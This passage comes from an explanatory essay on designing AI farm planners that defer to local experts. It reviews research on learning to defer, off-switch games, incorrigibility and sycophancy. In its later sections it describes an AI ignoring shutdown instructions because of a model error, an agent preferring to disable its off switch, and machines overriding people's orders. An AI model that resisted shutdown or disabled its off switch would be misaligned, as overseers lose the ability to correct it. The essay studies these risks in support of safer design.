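Knowledge that is part of a continuing practice is harder to bring into a system, because the design project ends and the practice goes on. The charity's formulas record what participants believed in 2018. Thirteen of them answered another 50 to 100 questions during the project to update their formulas, and somebody would have to keep asking for as long as the system runs. The Syrian programme came closer to keeping up with practice by repeating the selection every season. Before choosing, the farmers in a village told each other how they had managed their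 plots, and they relied heavily on what they heard. In Örebro, the repair workers proposed that teams plan their own work and that everyone learn every task, so that they would not need to put what they knew into ISA-KLAR.

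## Can an AI be trained to ask and to defer to people on the spot?

Farmers and typographers can contribute some of what they know while designers are building a system. But a drain may block a year after the last design workshop, so a planner also has to recognise when someone on the spot has knowledge it lacks. Researchers have developed several training methods for this. The simplest teach a system to pass some cases to a person. More ambitious ones teach it to ask that person for a particular fact, or to treat their objections as evidence about what its goals should be.

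### Passing the case to an expert

Learning to defer trains a system to decide cases and, at the same time, to choose which cases a human expert should decide instead. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, set out the usual objective. Training minimises the average cost over many past cases, where

cost if the system decides = 1 if the system is wrong, 0 if it is right

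cost if the expert decides = δ + (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if she is right)

and δ is the price of the expert's time. A well-trained system hands over a case when its own chance of error exceeds hers by more than δ. Suppose δ is 0.05 and a farmer misjudges 10 per cent of fields. A planner that is wrong about 25 per cent of valley fields and 8 per cent of hill fields should leave the valley to her and decide the hills itself.

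To learn this, the system needs only her past answers and what turned out to be right. She never has to explain herself, so the method could work even for the physician who spotted syphilis without being able to say how. But the method wastes knowledge when she and the system each know part of the answer.

Pugnana and colleagues show this with a small example. Two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four possible answers is right. The system has access to one fact and the expert to the other. In farming terms, the planner might have data showing whether heavy rain is coming, while the farmer knows whether her drain is blocked, and each of the four combinations has a different best sowing date.

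If the combinations are equally likely, the farmer and the planner can each rule out two dates and must guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. The planner cannot tell when her guess is better than its own, so no rule for choosing between their guesses is right more than half the time. If both guess at random, even a rule that always picked the correct guess when there was one would fail in a quarter of cases, because both guesses would be wrong. If the farmer tells the planner about the drain, it picks the right date every time.

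### Asking for a fact

Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative "learning to ask." They train one predictor on the system's own data and another that also uses whatever the expert supplies, which could be a verdict, a measurement or a page of notes. Because the expert can answer only a limited number of questions, the system ranks cases by how much her answer should reduce the expected error and asks about the highest-ranked ones. A planner that can phone only 20 of 100 farmers would phone the 20 whose answers should reduce its error most.

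Doctors do know facts of this sort. Pugnana and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to admit a patient with bleeding in the gut. Doctors may consider whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a standard nine-item risk score leaves out.

They tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays that at least three doctors had each read. When a simulated doctor supplied only a verdict, healthy or not, asking did no better than deferring. When the system received an estimate for each of four conditions, asking was up to about 5 per cent more accurate than deferring, but the system had to consult on 90 per cent of the images to reach that gain. Asking beat both the doctor alone and the system alone only when the system consulted on at least 95 per cent of the images, which would save doctors very little time.

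The richer answers gave the share of doctors who had reported each condition, so the asking system in effect received a whole panel's opinions, while the deferring system received one opinion drawn at random from the panel. Some of the gain may therefore come from consulting more doctors rather than from asking a better question.

The system also asked the same question every time. Pugnana and colleagues leave open how a system should choose what to ask. Choosing the question may be the larger problem for a planner that does not know there is a sluice to ask about.

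### When the records hide the expert's reasons

Both methods learn from past cases with known right answers, but many records have selective labels instead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a method for this problem in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*.

Their system cannot work out the exact average result of each option, because it does not know what the expert knew. It can work out a range if somebody assumes a limit, Λ, on how far private information swayed the expert's choices. Suppose farmers planted the new crop on half of the fields that look alike in the data, which is odds of 1 to 1. If Λ is 2, a farmer's private information could have moved the odds for any one field to anywhere between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, or a chance between 33 and 67 per cent. A Λ of 1 means that farmers had no relevant private information. The larger Λ is, the wider the ranges.

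The system then scores deferring by how much the ranges overlap. In the paper's example, one option's average result lies between 5 and 15 and the other's between 8 and 18. The overlap, from 8 to 15, covers 7 of the 13 units the ranges span together, so the score for deferring is 7/13, or 0.54. If the ranges did not overlap, one option would be better whatever the expert knew, and the score would be 0. The system also scores the two options by the midpoints of their ranges, 10 and 13, and shrinks the difference between them when the ranges are wide, which gives scores of 0.39 and 0.61.

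The system acts on the highest of the three scores. If it matched these scores exactly, it would choose the better-looking option without consulting anyone, even though the ranges overlap by more than half. The data don't make that choice necessary, because the overlap and the midpoint score measure different things, and neither includes the cost of a phone call or a ruined harvest.

On simulated data, the method lost less than the other learned methods at nearly every assumed Λ. On a partly artificial dataset, it did best among the learned methods while deferring less than a third as often as one close rival. Its main weakness is that nobody can determine Λ from the records. It also has the most trouble accommodating the best experts. For example, if farmers never planted the new crop on a field that floods, their private knowledge reduced the odds of planting it there to zero, and no finite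 Λ allows for that. The method also assumes that the expert who takes over will decide as the expert in the records did.

### Experts change, and so do their answers

That last assumption often fails. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. The radiologists correctly cleared about 83 per cent of healthy scans in the early morning and 72 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent accuracy and passes her fewer cases when it drops.

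One test of the system replayed the real answers of three people who had each sorted 200 pictures. The system was right more often than one that treated people as constant, by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning each person's usual pattern over a session. Feedback on recent answers added little until the person departed from that pattern.

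The system can measure an expert's accuracy only on the cases it passes to her. Suppose a planner is right about 80 per cent of fields and its farmer about 70 per cent, so it stops asking her. Over the next few years she improves to 90 per cent, but the planner has no data that would show this. If it had kept asking her about one field in twenty and followed her answers, it would have lost half a percentage point of accuracy while she was worse, and it could have gained ten points once the data showed she was better. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional deferral of this kind. They also warn that an employer could use such records to monitor workers, and people who expect that may stop answering frankly.

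Passing cases to people can make those people less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral systems pass on an unbalanced mix of cases. In one set of X-rays, 3 per cent of the training images showed a rare condition. Three methods that each deferred a tenth of all images passed on 38 to 48 per cent of the images that showed it.

To see how such a mixture affects people, they asked 226 participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants did worse on whichever type they saw most. They recognised 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when half of the pictures were smooth, 62 per cent when nine in ten were, and 79 per cent when one in ten was. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people came to distrust a long run of identical answers and changed one to break it, as students do in multiple-choice exams.

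The participants were amateurs who got no feedback, and the explanation is tentative. Still, the learning-to-defer objective treats the expert's error rate as fixed, and in this study the choice of cases changed it. A farmer who is asked only about fields that the planner suspects of flooding might start calling some of them dry because so many floods in a row seem unlikely. Telling her how the planner picked the fields is a simple precaution that Pesenti and colleagues also propose.

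A planner must also decide when to offer people advice. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) trained a system to show advice only where it should improve the person's decision. In two user studies, this worked about as well as or better than letting people request advice, depending on the task. People seem to have followed the advice less when the system volunteered it than when they asked for it.

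### An agent that is unsure of the goal

All these methods need somebody to say what counts as a good result, which is hard when a family cannot spell out everything it wants from a harvest. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this difficulty as a game between a person and a machine, an early version of what researchers now call assistance games. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, and only she knows that. The machine therefore gains by learning what she wants and she gains by teaching it, so nobody has to add learning or teaching as a separate aim.

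In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies by hand, choosing between paperclips and staples, while a machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only the two items she makes herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A machine that assumed she was doing this would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, she signals that she likes them about equally, and the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the machine's.

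People who know that a machine is learning from them have reason to behave differently. Amazon's drivers in 2018 weren't trying to teach a planner when they delivered parcels, so a program that copies their routes may misread them, as the machine misread the two paperclips.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same idea to ask when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. The machine proposes an action. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve or refuse. With the two crops, going ahead means replacing the old crop with the new one, which gains 2 tonnes on a dry field and loses 3 on a field that floods. If 30 per cent of fields flood, the planner's reason to wait for a farmer who always knows her field is the value of her information, the same 0.9 tonnes as before:

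chance that the action is harmful × harm when it is = 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 tonnes.

The planner calculates the value of waiting from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Her approval is worth 0.9 tonnes whatever the planner believes, but if it puts the chance of a flood at 5 per cent, it calculates a gain of only 0.15 tonnes from waiting, and if it is certain that the field is dry, it calculates no gain at all.

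In the basic game, waiting does no harm and the person never errs, so any doubt is reason enough to wait. Real farmers take time to answer and are sometimes mistaken. If a farmer judges 80 per cent of fields correctly, letting her decide changes the average result by 2.8p − 0.4 tonnes a field, where p is the chance of a flood. This is a gain only when p is above about 14 per cent. A planner that wrongly estimates p at 5 per cent will therefore override her, and if p is actually 30 per cent, it loses 0.44 tonnes a field by doing so.

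Overriding people is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a machine that is too uncertain about what people want has a strong incentive to wait, but is too inefficient to be useful. For example, an AI planner with that much uncertainty would call every farmer about every field.

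The machine in the game is also mainly uncertain about what the person wants, but a planner is often missing a fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a machine might know exactly what a person wants and still choose something she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks "some key datum" that she has.

### Wrong models and withheld facts

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if people sometimes give poor orders, a machine that works out what they want from all their orders so far, and acts on that, does better on average than one that always obeys. The proof assumes that the machine has a correct model of what people could want. If the model leaves out something people care about, the machine obeys less than it should, and always obeying may be better. Adding irrelevant things to the model makes the machine obey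 more.

Suppose a planner compares seeds only by yield and price. A farmer orders a seed that yields less and costs more than another, because its stalks survive a week under water. No way of weighing yield against price could justify her order, so a planner that trusts its model concludes that she made a mistake.

The order is good evidence that the planner's model lacks something. Milli and colleagues use this idea to detect incomplete models. Under one common way of estimating what people want, a machine with a complete model should obey nearly every first order. A machine that refuses first orders should therefore treat its refusals as a sign that its model may be incomplete, and become more obedient. A farm adviser could easily do the same by asking a farmer for her reasons whenever her choice looks wrong on everything it measures.

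*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes how a machine designed to learn from people can still ignore their instructions to shut down if its model of their wishes contains a programming error, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. One proposed safeguard tests whether the machine's model predicts what people propose, but it works only if the rest of the model is sound.

Deference also weakens when an AI can get the same information elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that in that case an agent may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. If a satellite shows which drains have blocked, a planner has less reason to ask the farmer about them. That does no harm if the satellite shows everything she would have said, but she may know that another farmer downstream is about to clear a drain.

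Original versions of the game gave the person every fact that the machine had. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

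| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person approves on version 2.0, where running the code has an average payoff of +2, and refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −1. The overall average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. So the AI does better by sometimes acting without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its aims.

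The AI could do better still by telling her which code it has. She would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the decision would stay with her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. With only limited communication, giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a few words can make the best-behaved AI defer less often, although their joint payoff never falls. Counting how often a planner defers is therefore a poor way to judge whether it uses what people know.

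### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Training a language model on people's ratings may discourage it from asking questions if people rate each reply by itself. Suppose a farmer asks when to sow but doesn't say which of her four fields she means. The best date is this week for three of them and ten days later for the low one. An adviser that answers "this week" is right 75 per cent of the time. To a rater who reads nothing else, that answer looks clear and helpful, while asking which field she means looks evasive.

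Developers can instead let the conversation continue and rate how it ends. If a right answer scores 1 and each extra exchange subtracts 0.1, asking scores 0.9 and answering at once scores 0.75 on average. If the same date suited 19 of her 20 fields, answering at once would score 0.95, and the question would waste her time. Training on such scores should teach a model when a question is worth asking. Models in the *MIRAGE* test of plant and pest questions were weak at deciding when to ask.

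Whether this training works depends largely on who plays the farmer. Real farmers can hardly sit through the thousands of conversations it takes, so the easiest substitute is a second language model. That model could say which field the farmer means, because developers would have supplied that fact, but it could not mention the neighbour's sluice unless somebody had thought of sluices. The trained adviser would therefore have the same limit as a fixed list of questions, which covers only what somebody thought of in advance.

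Written principles might cover more cases. A developer can write down how a model should treat people who know a place better than it does, and train the model on that text. One principle might be to find out why an arrangement exists before advising anyone to replace it. That principle would apply to an arrangement for taking turns at a shared canal, even if nobody had put canals on a list.

But a principle leaves the weighing to the model. A planner following it would try to learn how the turns work, but would still have to decide whether to keep an arrangement that always leaves a widow's plot until last. Developers also cannot assume that a model will apply the principle beyond its training examples, so they would have to test the model on crops, languages and claims that the training left out.

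### Deference without flattery

A model that learns to defer to people may learn to agree with them about everything. Suppose a farmer says that her low field will flood, and also that a certain weedkiller is harmless to sesame. She has watched the field for twenty years and is right about it 80 per cent of the time. If the planner had put the chance of a flood at 30 per cent, her warning should raise it to 63 per cent. She is right about chemistry 60 per cent of the time. Using field trials and the product label, the planner puts the chance that the weedkiller is harmless at 2 per cent. Her claim should raise that to 3 per cent, and the planner should still tell her not to spray.

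Training on approval does not teach the planner to tell these two claims apart, because the farmer will probably be pleased if it agrees with both. A rater in an office could look up the weedkiller and mark down a reply that agreed with her about it. He could not look up her field, so he would have to guess whether the planner should have agreed. Only the season's weather and harvest can settle that. Learning to defer is less prone to flattery because it trains on what turned out to be right, but it needs a record of outcomes, and few planners have recorded how farmers' claims turned out.

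When a farmer says a field stays wet, a planner can ask how many days it was wet last year, or suggest looking at it after the next heavy rain, instead of simply agreeing or refusing. If she can hold back that field while sowing the others, and has good grounds for what she says, the planner can advise doing so without treating her claim as proved.

The paired questions suggested earlier for farm advisers would show whether a model uses a local fact. To find out whether it defers to the right people, researchers would also have to vary who is speaking and what is at stake while keeping the words the same. Suppose the planner is choosing between the two crops from earlier in a district where 20 per cent of fields flood, and somebody says that a field floods and advises the old crop. If a failed harvest counts as 0, the old crop is the better choice when the chance of a flood is above 40 per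 cent. If failure counts as a loss of 3 tonnes for the family, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

| Who says that the field floods | Chance of a flood afterwards | Better crop if failure counts as 0 | Better crop if failure counts as −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its farmer, right about 80% of fields | 50% | Old | Old |
| Its farmer, right about 60% of fields | 27% | New | Old |
| A seed dealer who has never seen it, no better than a coin toss | 20% | New | New |

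A planner that always flatters the speaker recommends the old crop every time, and one that always ignores the speaker recommends the new crop every time. Each gets three of the six cases right. The test needs both knowledgeable farmers and dealers, because the first planner would get every case right with only knowledgeable farmers, and the second would with only dealers. The test would also need false claims, such as the one about the weedkiller, and speakers who repeat themselves or get angry without adding any facts.

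None of the studies above runs such a test on a language model. Mou and colleagues vary an expert's track record, but their experts sort pictures and do not argue. Garber and colleagues vary who can see what, but only in theory. It would be easy to write a set of questions that vary the speaker's access to the facts, her track record and the stakes.
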